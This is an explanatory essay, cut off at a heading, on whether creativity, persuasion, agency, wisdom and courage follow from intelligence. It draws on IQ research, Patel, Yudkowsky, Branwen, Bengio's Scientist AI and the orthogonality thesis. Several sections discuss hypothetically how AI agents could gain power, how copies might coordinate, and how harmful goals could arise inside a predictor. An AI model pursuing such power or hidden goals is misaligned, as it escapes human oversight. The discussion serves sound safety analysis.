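# Are creativity, agency, wisdom and courage separate from intelligence, or do they follow from it?

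## What is being asked, and the terms it turns on

Psychologists, philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how intelligence relates to other qualities that people admire in a mind, such as creativity, agency, persuasiveness, wisdom, courage and love. Some think these qualities are separate from intelligence, so a person or a machine could be very intelligent and have little of the rest. Others think they are part of intelligence, or that a sufficiently intelligent mind will eventually acquire them.

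In everyday talk, the dispute usually starts from an example, such as a brilliant physicist who cannot run a meeting or a country. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel writes in *the mistake of conflating intelligence* that "the physicists are not running the world." The usual reply is that leading people is also something the brain does. *Isn't intelligence overrated?* makes this point by noting that the kidneys do not produce charisma. It is a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of AI.

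That reply concerns how much the word "intelligence" covers. People who give it often also predict that a mind that is intelligent enough will, with time and experience, acquire the capacities it lacks (the intelligence-plus-time argument). Someone could accept that charisma is something the brain does and still doubt that the physicist would ever learn it, or ever want to.

### Three senses of "intelligence"

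Measured intelligence is what IQ tests score. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number called the general factor, or *g*. Hundreds of studies since 1904 have found that *g* accounts for around 40% of the variation in scores on a diverse set of tests, according to *Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci*; other estimates run up to 60%. The rest reflects narrower abilities, such as memory or spatial reasoning, and the particular tests used. The choice of tests has little effect on *g* itself. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* (Warne, Golightly and Black, 2022) notes that the *g* factors from different test batteries are often almost interchangeable. Researchers disagree about what *g* is. *Individual Differences in Attention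 and Intelligence* explains that most treat it as a real attribute that causes people to score as they do, but it could also be only a consequence of the scores, a summary that doesn't correspond to any single attribute.

The definition of intelligence as goal achievement comes from AI research. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) recounts that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter examined more than 70 existing definitions and arrived at this one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They wanted a definition that would fit machines as well as people, and in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* they conceded that some researchers who study intelligence would object to it. On this definition, power follows almost directly from intelligence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) states this inference explicitly, saying that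 if two agents of clearly different intelligence have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one will typically succeed. The inference needs little evidence because the definition already measures intelligence by success at reaching goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" in a broad sense, to mean everything that human brains can do and mouse brains cannot, including moving a crowd to tears and aiming a rifle. GreaterWrong's reference page *General intelligence* illustrates how this sense differs from IQ with an analogy from flight. Someone who wants to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up at all, and would get little help from a "Fly-Q" that ranks individual pigeons by speed and turning radius. Similarly, correlations can only pick up ways in which people differ, so IQ studies would barely detect a capacity that every human shares and every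 mouse lacks, however much it depended on the human brain.

The three senses lead to different conclusions about a politician with an IQ of 110, higher than about three people in four, who wins national elections for twenty years. By measured intelligence, the politician is bright but unremarkable, and the talent for winning must come mostly from something else. By goal achievement, the victories are evidence of great intelligence. Patel describes someone arguing to him that, by this definition, Donald Trump would be the most intelligent person alive, and Stalin perhaps the most intelligent who ever lived. (That conclusion is somewhat hasty, because the definition requires success in a *wide range* of environments, and elections in one country are a narrow sample.) In the broad sense, the politician's charm is part of intelligence by definition. But the physicist has nearly all the same human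 capacities, so the broad sense can't be used to rank the two.

Ordinary usage sits somewhere between these senses. In Sternberg's *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (1985), 30 adults in New Haven rated how characteristic each of 156 behaviours was of an ideally intelligent, an ideally creative and an ideally wise person. Across the behaviours, the ratings for intelligence and wisdom correlated at 0.75, those for intelligence and creativity at 0.33, and those for creativity and wisdom at 0.27. Business professors, who rated their own list, saw creativity and wisdom as mildly opposed (−0.24). Earlier work by Sternberg and colleagues had found that laypeople count social competence, including a readiness to admit mistakes, as part of intelligence. These studies measured what people mean by the words, not whether wise people score well on tests. They suggest that two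 people can disagree about the physicist without disagreeing about any fact.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth, vary in the same way. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) builds its score from ten components taken from the model of abilities behind human intelligence tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also uses ten faculties, but they include social cognition and "executive functions" such as planning and inhibition, so it is further from IQ and closer to what the politician is good at.

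### Where "non-cognitive" comes from

Researchers often call the other qualities "non-cognitive". Economists adopted the word for whatever helps people succeed but IQ and achievement tests don't measure. *Fostering and Measuring Skills* (Kautz, Heckman and colleagues, 2014) traces the modern literature to 1976 work by Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis. The paper's own list includes perseverance, self-control, empathy, humility and trust.

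The best-known case is the General Educational Development (GED) exam, which Americans who drop out of high school can take to certify that they are equivalent to graduates. Those who pass have test scores equivalent to graduates', but Rubinstein and Heckman (2001) reported in *The Importance of Noncognitive Skills* that they do much worse at finishing college and in the labour market. In *Assessment of Social-Emotional, Soft, Character, Behavioral, and Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Skills*, Kyllonen and Zu (2025) judge that the evidence favours a real difference in skills over the alternative explanation that employers might simply prefer a diploma.

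The label "non-cognitive" refers to what tests miss without specifying what that is, and taken literally it is wrong. James Heckman, the economist most associated with the GED work, described GED holders in the University of Chicago Chronicle as "wise guys" who lack the ability to think ahead, persist in tasks or adapt. Thinking ahead is a form of thinking. D'Eon (2015), in *Non-cognitive does not work; we need a new name*, makes the same complaint on behalf of medical educators, who regard ethical reasoning and even empathy as learned skills that take thought. Kyllonen and Zu report that the psychologist Samuel Messick used the term in 1978 while noting its problems, and that he blamed Benjamin Bloom for having claimed "cognitive" for a particular set of skills in 1956. No replacement has won general acceptance. Duckworth and Yeager (2015), in *Measurement Matters*, settle for "personal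 qualities other than cognitive ability".

The tests also do not cleanly separate intelligence from other traits. Every measure of a skill measures performance on some task, as Kautz and colleagues stress, and performance depends on effort. Offering young children candy for correct answers can raise their test scores by a standard deviation, or 15 points on an IQ scale. A low IQ score can therefore reflect low motivation. A poor personality score can likewise reflect weak comprehension, because a person who reads poorly may misunderstand the questionnaire.

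### What a mind can do and what it tends to do

A capacity is something a mind can do, and a disposition is something it tends or wants to do. Intelligence tests are designed to measure capacity, so people take them in a quiet room, with a time limit, and are told to do their best. Personality questionnaires are designed to measure disposition, through questions about how people usually behave. Ackerman (2018), in *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations*, describes this as the contrast between maximal performance and typical behaviour, and gives it as one reason the two kinds of test correlate so weakly. Intelligence and character may therefore seem more separate than they are, because one is measured by people's best performance and the other by their usual behaviour.

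The table orders the six traits from mostly capacity to mostly disposition. Their placement is a matter of judgement, especially in the middle.

| Trait | Meaning | Capacity involved | Disposition involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | Changing what other people believe or do | Reading people, choosing words | Some wish to influence others |
| Creativity | Producing things that are both original and useful | Generating and judging ideas | Curiosity, willingness to depart from custom |
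| Practical wisdom | Good judgement about what to do and what is worth doing | Foresight, understanding of people | Caring about the right things, listening |
| Agency | Setting goals and pursuing them persistently without prompting | Planning | Initiative, persistence |
| Courage | Doing what seems right or necessary in spite of fear or danger | Judging the danger correctly | Acting anyway |
| Love | Caring about others for their own sake | Understanding what is good for them | The caring itself |

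Even creativity requires some inclination. Warne and colleagues suggest that many people may have the capacity to be creative but choose not to use it. Laboratory studies usually measure creative potential through divergent thinking, which means producing many varied ideas from one prompt, such as uses for a brick. A good score shows that a person can produce ideas when asked, but not whether they do so unprompted. *Intelligence and Creativity* warns against treating such a score as direct evidence of how creative someone is.

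The intelligence-plus-time argument is easiest to believe for capacities, since a mind that wants to persuade people can study how to do it. For dispositions, the argument also needs a reason why knowing how to be brave or loving would lead a mind to become so. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit on what it could ultimately want. If he is right, intelligence alone doesn't provide that reason.

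### Four ways a trait can relate to intelligence

A trait may be part of intelligence, which is how many psychologists classify creative ability. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* notes that most models of intelligence have included creative ability as a narrower ability under *g*, alongside others such as memory. If a trait is part of intelligence, good tests of it should correlate with other mental tests.

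A person may instead learn the trait by using intelligence, much as people build a vocabulary. If so, intelligence should matter more as people get more time and practice, and an intelligent person who never tries should not have the trait at all. The influence can also run the other way, with a disposition raising a test score. Ackerman recounts the psychologist Raymond Cattell's suggestion that people who prefer books to company end up with larger vocabularies.

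Some traits may require a minimum level of intelligence without being guaranteed by it, a relationship researchers call "necessary but not sufficient". *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* describes intelligence as possibly having this relationship to creativity, with sustained creative work unlikely below the minimum and not guaranteed above it. On a graph of the two traits, the corner for low intelligence and high creativity would be nearly empty, and the rest would be full.

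The trait may also be independent of intelligence, so that knowing someone's IQ doesn't help you predict it. Edward Thorndike, an early psychologist of learning, thought this almost never happened. He wrote that superiority in one desirable trait implies superiority in any other, including virtue and goodwill, but he offered no data. When Irving Lorge later collected roughly 200 correlations between intelligence and personality scales, half were between -0.15 and 0.15, though a quarter were above 0.30.

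A positive correlation fits any of these relations except independence, so it doesn't show which of the others holds. Robert Sternberg and Linda O'Hara described five possible relations between intelligence and creativity alone and, according to Warne and colleagues, found some evidence for each.

### How to read a correlation

A correlation, written *r*, is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together. For example, someone with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average, because the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual unit of spread, is 15. The best guess for this person's other trait is 2 × *r* standard deviations above average. If *r* is 0.25, the guess is half a standard deviation above average. That is about the 69th percentile, or higher than 69 people in 100, while the person's IQ is higher than about 98 in 100.

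The square of the correlation is the share of variation that the two measures have in common. Here it is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, or about 6%. Skipping this step is a common mistake. For example, a GreaterWrong page states that a correlation of 0.67 between pupils' French and English marks means that one predicts 67% of the variation in the other, but the correct figure is 45%.

The best guess is an average, and individuals vary widely around it. The last column below gives the share of people with an IQ of 130 who would be below average on the other trait, assuming both traits follow a bell curve.

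| *r* | Variation in common | Best guess at IQ 130 | Below average despite IQ 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 58th percentile | 42% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 69th percentile | 30% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 84th percentile | 12% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 93rd percentile | 1% |

At a correlation of 0.25, clever people who lack the trait are easy to find, so pointing to a few of them does not refute a link. A correlation of this size also does little to predict whether any one person has the trait. Researchers disagree about how to label such values. Stankov and Lee (2025), in *Non-Cognitive Predictors*, cite a convention that calls 0.10 small, 0.20 medium and 0.30 large, but adopt a stricter one of their own that counts everything up to 0.20 as small.

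Two features of real studies distort these numbers. The first is range restriction. If a study includes only people with similar IQs, such as students at a selective university, IQ predicts less within that group. If the true correlation is 0.50 and selection on IQ halves the spread of scores, the correlation among those selected falls to about 0.28. Selection on several qualities at once can even reverse the sign. According to an abstract that Bownds (2019) reproduces in *Cognitive and noncognitive predictors of success*, the profiles of cadets arriving at the US military academy at West Point differed slightly by cognitive ability, which correlated negatively with grit, a measure of perseverance. Admission may explain some of this, because applicants with weaker test scores need other strengths to get in, and those weak on both don't. Statistical corrections for range restriction exist,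 but Kyllonen and Zu pass on a warning that they can mislead, because selection on qualities like perseverance is often indirect and unmeasured.

Measurement error also pulls correlations towards zero. Someone who retakes a short questionnaire about courage a month later will score somewhat differently, and this random noise cannot correlate with anything. If the true correlation were 0.40, a study using a very reliable IQ test (reliability 0.9, where 1 is perfect) and a mediocre questionnaire (0.6) would find about 0.29. Researchers can correct for this too, and they usually use the Greek letter ρ for corrected figures. Even after Ackerman and Heggestad corrected the correlations between personality and ability, their average estimates rarely exceeded 0.20.

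Correlations also measure only straight-line relationships. Ackerman points out that for traits such as dominance or agreeableness, the desirable level may be in the middle, with too much or too little causing problems. If intelligent people cluster in that middle, the correlation could be near zero even though intelligence and the trait are closely connected.

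## Arguments over whether intelligence includes creativity, persuasion and agency

Yudkowsky defended the broad sense of "intelligence" long before he wrote the book with Soares, in *The Power of Intelligence*, a 2007 essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation he co-founded. He writes that the word makes people think of a chess grandmaster who can't get a date, or a professor who would be lost outside a university. People with this picture see little to fear in a very intelligent machine, because they think success also takes charisma, weapons and money.

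He answers that human brains produced all of these, including guns and money. An observer five million years ago would have bet on the animals with claws, shells or venom, which our ancestors lacked. Yet their descendants built rifles and nuclear weapons, and invented money, which exists only because people keep believing in it. Yudkowsky also says the brain can search through chains of cause and effect for a way to do something that looks impossible, and that people sometimes call this ability creativity. On this view, creativity is close to the core of intelligence.

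In their 2025 restatement on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the comparison with mice and agree that nerds don't run the world. They add that charisma is partly unconscious, which may be why charm seems so unlike book learning and why charming people often can't explain how they do it.

### What the broad definition settles

One reply is that brains also do many things that nobody calls intelligence, such as controlling breathing and causing seasickness. So the fact that charisma comes from the brain doesn't show that it is a form of intelligence.

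The comparison with mice answers part of this objection. A mouse's brain also controls its breathing, so the definition excludes breathing. But humans can also hold grudges for decades, die for their country or feel ashamed of their accent, and mice presumably can't. Read literally, the definition would count these as intelligence too. Yudkowsky and Soares probably don't intend that, because their examples are all powers, such as walking on the Moon or moving a crowd. But if only powers count, the definition leaves out the dispositions that determine how anyone uses them.

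Yudkowsky and Soares can define intelligence broadly enough to include charisma, since writers may say what they mean by a term. They are warning about a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, which would be charismatic by definition. However, the definition cannot show that AI companies are building such a machine. Whether engineering ability and persuasiveness arrive together in a machine is a question of fact, and a system could surpass every human engineer and still be poor at winning people over.

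Yudkowsky's 2007 essay makes the factual claim that "one trick" cured smallpox, built aeroplanes, cultivated wheat and tamed fire. If a single mechanism produces all human abilities, whoever builds it gets charm as well as engineering skill. Yudkowsky admits that scientists don't agree on how the trick works. His main evidence for it is that humans do all these things and other species do none of them. Comparisons between animal species affect how strong this evidence is. But humans could also have this range of abilities because their brains combine several mechanisms, in which case an engineer might reproduce some without the others.

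Groups of people developed guns and money. No one person invented the rifle, which came after thousands of generations of people copying and improving one another's tools. Someone facing an armed robber today is right that intelligence is no match for a gun. The essay is therefore better evidence of what many intelligent minds achieve together over a long time than of what one of them could do alone.

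### Patel's argument about power

In his May 2026 essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel challenges the expectation that a superintelligent machine will be powerful because it is intelligent. If intelligence means achieving goals, it is nearly the same thing as power, so saying that superintelligence will be powerful adds almost no information. The claim has content if intelligence means something like skill with abstract concepts, but the most powerful people don't have the most of that skill. Patel suspects that extreme power may be even less correlated with this kind of intelligence than with height.

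Defenders of the goal-achievement definition can reply that it requires success in many environments. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, makes this requirement precise by defining intelligence as an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. To estimate Stalin's score, someone would have to restart him many times in different positions, such as a clerk in Ohio or a fisherman in Peru, and see how often he got what he wanted. Nobody can run this test, and Genewein and colleagues say that they do not use the score literally.

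The other half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because physicists would not be running the world even if abstract intelligence mattered a great deal. Suppose that abstract intelligence and power both followed a bell curve and correlated at 0.50, which would be a strong link by the standards of this field. The most intelligent person in a city of a million would be about 4.75 standard deviations above average in intelligence, but the best guess for that person's power would be half of that, or about 2.4 standard deviations above average. At that level, roughly 8,700 people in the city would be more powerful. The absence of physicists from the top shows that other things matter too, which few people deny. Finding out how much intelligence matters requires records of who gains power, office and money.

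Patel's positive account of power is more interesting than the dilemma. He thinks that games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people, because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning and little else. Outside such games, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives him authority. On the other side, Patel cites Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Trevithick's talent did little for his own power, but Britain had many people like him, and together they helped it to build an empire. Patel borrows a general version of this point from the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ predicts the success of nations much better than that of individuals, because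 intelligent people make their neighbours more productive. (Estimates of national IQ are themselves disputed.)

If Patel is right, part of power is authority, which other people grant. They can grant it to a mediocre person or refuse it to a brilliant one, so it is not a personal trait. This is a problem for the broad definition as well as the narrow ones, because a president's authority, for example, is not a product of the president's brain.

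A reader who replied to Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum makes two points about how AI differs from people. The first is that thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI, all with the same goals, would have much less need for a leader they trust. People have different abilities and aims, so they need someone to direct them, and whoever does so gains power. Genewein and colleagues list related advantages of AI: developers can copy it together with everything it has learned, and the copies can share what they learn far faster than people can.

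This is a good answer to the part of Patel's argument about cooperation. Copies with the same goals would not have to persuade one another. But they would still lack whatever humans control and decline to hand over, such as a court's power to enforce a contract. The reply also assumes that the copies share goals. Genewein and colleagues consider that possible, but they also consider a varied population of AI systems that compete with each other, somewhat as firms do. Patel himself forecasts that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways. A firm staffed by thousands of copies would fit both his forecast and the reader's, so they disagree more about what to call the outcome than about the outcome itself.

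The reader also argues that a single AI could combine a great physicist's understanding of the world with Trump's feeling for people. Humans rarely have both, and each person sees only part of what is possible. Trump can direct enormous resources, but the reader thinks he has little idea of what physics would let him do with them. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he does not expect AI systems to gain much power from the way developers currently make them smarter, which is by training them on particular valuable tasks such as coding. The reader, too, is only claiming what an AI could do "in principle" if it trained on the right data.

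### The intelligence-plus-time argument

A stronger claim is that a sufficiently intelligent mind will pick up the politician's skills even if nobody tries to teach them. People often hint at this argument without spelling it out, so the version below is a reconstruction. None of the writers discussed here states it in these steps.

1. The trait is a skill, so having it is a matter of being able to do something.
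2. A mind can learn the skill from feedback, because the results of its attempts show it how to do better.
3. A sufficiently intelligent mind gets enough feedback, and enough time, to learn the skill well.
4. The mind has a reason to learn it, either for its own sake or because it helps with something else the mind wants.

If all four premises are true of a trait, a sufficiently intelligent mind will acquire it. The argument sets no limit on how long this takes, so an intelligent person may die before acquiring the trait. A physicist who can't run a meeting could perhaps have learned to, but spent thirty years on physics and had little desire to run anything. Because the physicist lacked time and motive, the failure doesn't show whether they had the ability to learn.

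Chai and Railton (2026), a computer scientist and a philosopher, support the premise about feedback in their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI*. They point out that anyone who acts expects some result, so every action is also a small experiment. When the result is different, the agent can correct its picture of the world. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it played better as they removed human guidance. But chess provides unusually good feedback, because each game ends in a clear result and a computer can play enormous numbers of games.

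Persuasion is the admired trait most like chess. A speaker can usually tell whether an audience is being persuaded, although people seldom explain why an argument didn't convince them, and some pretend to agree. An AI that holds a million conversations gets more practice than any politician, provided that the outcomes are recorded and used to improve it. Persuasion is also useful for almost any goal that involves other people, so a mind with goals would usually have a reason to learn it. All four premises look plausible for persuasion. They don't extend to the authority that Patel describes, because authority isn't a skill, though a persuasive mind would find it easier to obtain.

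Whether the second premise holds for creativity depends largely on the field. A mathematician who tries a strange new approach can check whether the proof works, but a novelist who tries one may wait decades for a verdict that critics may then reverse. When feedback is this slow and unreliable, extra intelligence helps less because there is less to learn from, so the premise is doubtful in such fields.

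Practical wisdom is even harder to learn from feedback. A person who advises a friend to leave a marriage sees one outcome and never learns what would have happened otherwise. Big political decisions also happen only once. An intelligent mind could make up for some of this by studying history, and a mind that lived for a thousand years would see more outcomes than any human has. But practical wisdom also includes judging what is worth doing, and it isn't obvious what would count as feedback on that.

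The argument fails at its first step for courage and love, because both are mostly dispositions. Practice may well strengthen them, but a mind could be fully able to act bravely and still not do so. Whether knowing better would change what it does is a separate question.

The last premise poses a particular problem for agency, because a mind without goals has no reason to learn anything, including how to pursue goals, so it can't acquire agency by wanting to. This hardly matters for people, because everybody wants something. In the case of AI, developers can train a model to be persistent because customers will pay for it. The model then becomes more agentic because its developers wanted it to, and not necessarily because of its own intelligence.

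An intelligent system also does not necessarily improve with time. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, points out in *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* that people use "intelligent" for two different properties. They call children intelligent because of what they can learn, and adults because of what they can do. Even humans can have one without the other, since a person with severe amnesia may keep great expertise but learn nothing new. AI developers typically separate the two by training a system, testing it and then deploying it. A system that stops learning when it is deployed will be no better at negotiating after its thousandth failure than after its first. More time helps such a system only if someone retrains it or gives it a way to keep what it has learned.

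### Whether "sufficiently intelligent" means anything

The argument also works only if intelligence comes in amounts, so that a mind can have enough of it. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that it does. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by the achievement of goals, but they stress that there are a great many possible goals and environments, and that a mind can be very good at handling some and very bad at others. Giving a mind a single score requires deciding how to divide up the tasks and how much each should count, and equally reasonable choices might produce very different scores. They conclude that no single ranking of minds is better than all the others.

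They expect AI to be a "strange" intelligence, combining superhuman abilities with surprising gaps in ways that no human does. So one absurd mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that humans lack it. Nor does an excellent IQ test score show that an AI has the other abilities that tend to accompany such a score in people.

They rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner for the doubtful claim that different human abilities correlate poorly. Research on *g* suggests the opposite. But their argument about machines doesn't depend on this claim, because the correlations in people come from human brains and upbringings and may not hold in systems with neither.

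Their argument doesn't apply when one mind is better than another at every task, because that mind ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence in a similar way, as superhuman ability in virtually all areas of human interest, and require it to outperform large groups of experts. A machine that met their definition would be persuasive and inventive, because the definition covers those abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that uneven systems are much more likely. Calling such a system "sufficiently intelligent" doesn't establish whether it has a particular ability, so someone has to check.

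### Agency: a separate quality or a by-product?

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set off a wide discussion in 2025 by saying that agency matters more than intelligence. *High Agency Matters* (2025), an essay about initiative in working life, quotes him as calling agency "significantly more powerful and significantly more scarce". Its power depends partly on its scarcity. If most people in a technology company are clever but few take the initiative, one more person who does will make a large difference there. Agency wouldn't necessarily matter more in a place where cleverness was scarce. The forum user ArisC raised a similar objection in *Agency vs Intelligence*, arguing that agency matters most in chaotic settings such as start-ups, while intelligence matters more where established processes drive the results.

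Karpathy's remark treats intelligence and agency as separate, but a year later he described them improving together. In a February 2026 comment that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work" before December 2025 and have basically worked since. He credited higher quality and greater "long-term coherence and tenacity". Tenacity is a large part of agency, but the comment doesn't show that it came from the intelligence, because developers may have trained for both.

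Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, gives reasons to expect intelligence and agency to grow together in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He was responding to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who suggested that a very capable AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and shows it to the driver. An agent makes the same calculation and then acts on it. Karnofsky thought that advanced AI could remain a tool because programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action.

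One of Branwen's objections is economic. If a human supervisor takes up half of a trading system's decision time, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. As the software improves, the human causes a growing share of the delay, and eventually of the errors. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, the human partners once contributed a good deal. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

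Branwen also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which examples to study, how long to think about each question and which experiment to run next. In statistics, a trial that adapts to its early results can often reach an answer with a fraction of the usual data. He adds a short proof that agents perform at least as well as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, and can do better wherever acting helps. He notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting.

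These are good reasons to think that agents will usually win, but "agency" has a broad meaning in them. Branwen's examples include neural networks that concentrate their computation on the most relevant part of an image. Such a network makes choices, but it doesn't set goals or persist with them for weeks. Chai and Railton break agency into seven capacities that come in degrees. An agent represents its surroundings, has goals, forms expectations, makes decisions, plans, learns from surprises, and does all this more or less independently. A robotic vacuum cleaner has some of these capacities to a slight degree. Chai and Railton argue that agency and intelligence had to evolve together in animals, since animals learn by acting. They also note that humans supply most of the final goals of today's AI agents. The evidence linking intelligence with agency is therefore much stronger for planning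 and learning than for having goals of one's own.

Drexler rejects the assumption that advanced AI has to be an agent. He sees intelligence as a resource for solving problems, and today's AI as a pool of models that people can copy, combine and apply to whatever they like. He sees no sign that these models will merge into a single being. He accepts that powerful agents are possible, but thinks they add surprisingly little, because other ways of organising the same intelligence are as capable and easier to manage. Events have supported Branwen's view of what companies would choose to build. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading companies are now concentrating on general-purpose agents. Drexler could still be right that other arrangements are as capable, because companies may choose agents for their cost or convenience.

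Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants to build an AI that is intelligent but has no goals. In a 2025 paper, he, Cohen and others propose such a system, which they call "Scientist AI". They divide agency into three "pillars": intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may have great intelligence and no ability to act. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning. A model trained only to predict text has no such preference, although later training usually gives it one. One part of Scientist AI would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use them to estimate how probable any given answer is.

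The 2025 paper acknowledges that the separation is easy to undo. A user could ask the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Together, the user and the system would be an agent. If this is right, intelligence doesn't include agency, but a short computer program could turn a sufficiently intelligent mind into an agent.

It is also possible that goals would appear inside the predictor without anyone adding them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address this worry with a mathematical bound:

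probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among predictors of similar accuracy, before training favours any of them. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share by. For example, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The theorem is reassuring only if the product of *R* and *C* is small. If greater accuracy tended to bring harmful goals with it, *R* would be large among the most accurate predictors. Bengio and his co-authors argue that *R* is tiny, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and the training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. They have not measured either number in a working system.

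The 2026 paper also answers the objection that a system without agency would lose out to agents. It proposes putting the agency in ordinary program code, which people can inspect. The code would run the searches and call the tools, while the predictor only estimated probabilities. This at least partly meets Branwen's economic argument, since the whole system could act without waiting for a human. It is less clear that this meets his argument about learning, because the predictor isn't allowed to learn by trying things and receiving rewards for what works. It can learn from records of past experiments, including the results of its own earlier advice, but only as data for a later round of training. Human scientists learn a great deal from other people's experiments, so this restriction might matter little, but nobody has yet trained a Scientist AI on the scale of the leading models to test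 this.

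## Arguments over whether knowing better makes a mind brave, loving or good

An intelligent mind could presumably learn what a brave or loving person would do. Philosophers have disagreed since ancient Athens about whether it would then do the same.

### Plato, Aristotle and Hume

In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody does wrong knowingly. Most people disagree, because they think someone can know that another drink will hurt them and still be overcome by the pleasure of it. Socrates replies that a pleasure close at hand looks bigger than it is, just as a nearby object does. A drinker who measured correctly would see that tomorrow's pain outweighs tonight's pleasure, and would stop.

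This is plausible if the drinker only wants the best balance of pleasure over pain and is mistaken about how to get it. It doesn't obviously apply to a thief who correctly calculates that stealing will give him that balance. Plato tried to address such cases in other dialogues by arguing that injustice harms the unjust person most of all.

Plato's *Laches* applies the same idea to courage. The general Nicias defines courage as knowledge of what should inspire fear or confidence, and Laches, another general, objects that courage and wisdom are different things. Socrates instead gets Nicias to agree that the same knowledge covers past, present and future, so someone who knew which future things to fear would know about good and evil in general. That knowledge would amount to the whole of virtue, so Nicias has not defined courage in particular. Protagoras, in the dialogue named after him, holds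 that skill can make people bold, but that courage comes from a person's nature and upbringing.

Aristotle replied in the *Nicomachean Ethics* by distinguishing cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to find the means to any end, so a bad person can be very clever. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and good ends, which Aristotle thought people get from a character formed by habit. It also requires experience, which is why he thought young people could excel at geometry but not at practical wisdom.

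Aristotle also accepted that people act against their better judgement, which the Greeks called *akrasia*. He conceded that someone overcome by desire may know better only in the way that a drunk can recite poetry. But as Bloomfield explains in *Some Intellectual Aspects of the Cardinal Virtues*, Aristotle distinguished between the temperate person, who isn't tempted, the person who is tempted but resists, and the person who gives in, though all three may know equally well that they shouldn't have a drink.

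On Aristotle's account, then, a wicked genius is possible if "genius" means cleverness, and impossible by definition if it includes practical wisdom.

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason can discover facts and find ways to get what we want, but only desires move us to act. Someone who learns that a drink is poisoned refuses it because they want to live. Hume thought that even a person who would rather see the world destroyed than have their finger scratched makes no error of reasoning.

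### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states the modern version: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which is close to what Aristotle called cleverness. So a superintelligent machine could care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

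He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Under Bostrom's thesis, almost any combination of intelligence and goodness is possible, though some may be more common than others. Finding that clever people are on average kinder, or less kind, would therefore not refute the thesis. Bostrom also doesn't claim that engineers could easily give a machine whichever goal they chose, or that a superintelligence would misunderstand ethics.

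Hume's theory supports the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. He argues that even if some beliefs can move people to act without a desire, a strong enough desire for something else could outweigh them. He adds that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a mind could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The forum post *The domain of orthogonality* counters that moral truths of this kind would rule out a large share of the combinations of intelligence and goals.

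Bostrom's answer works for his narrow sense of intelligence. In the broad sense that Yudkowsky and Soares use, intelligence includes understanding right and wrong, because humans can do that and mice can't, so a mind without that understanding would lack part of intelligence. This possibility is worrying because such a mind might still be able to outwit everyone.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

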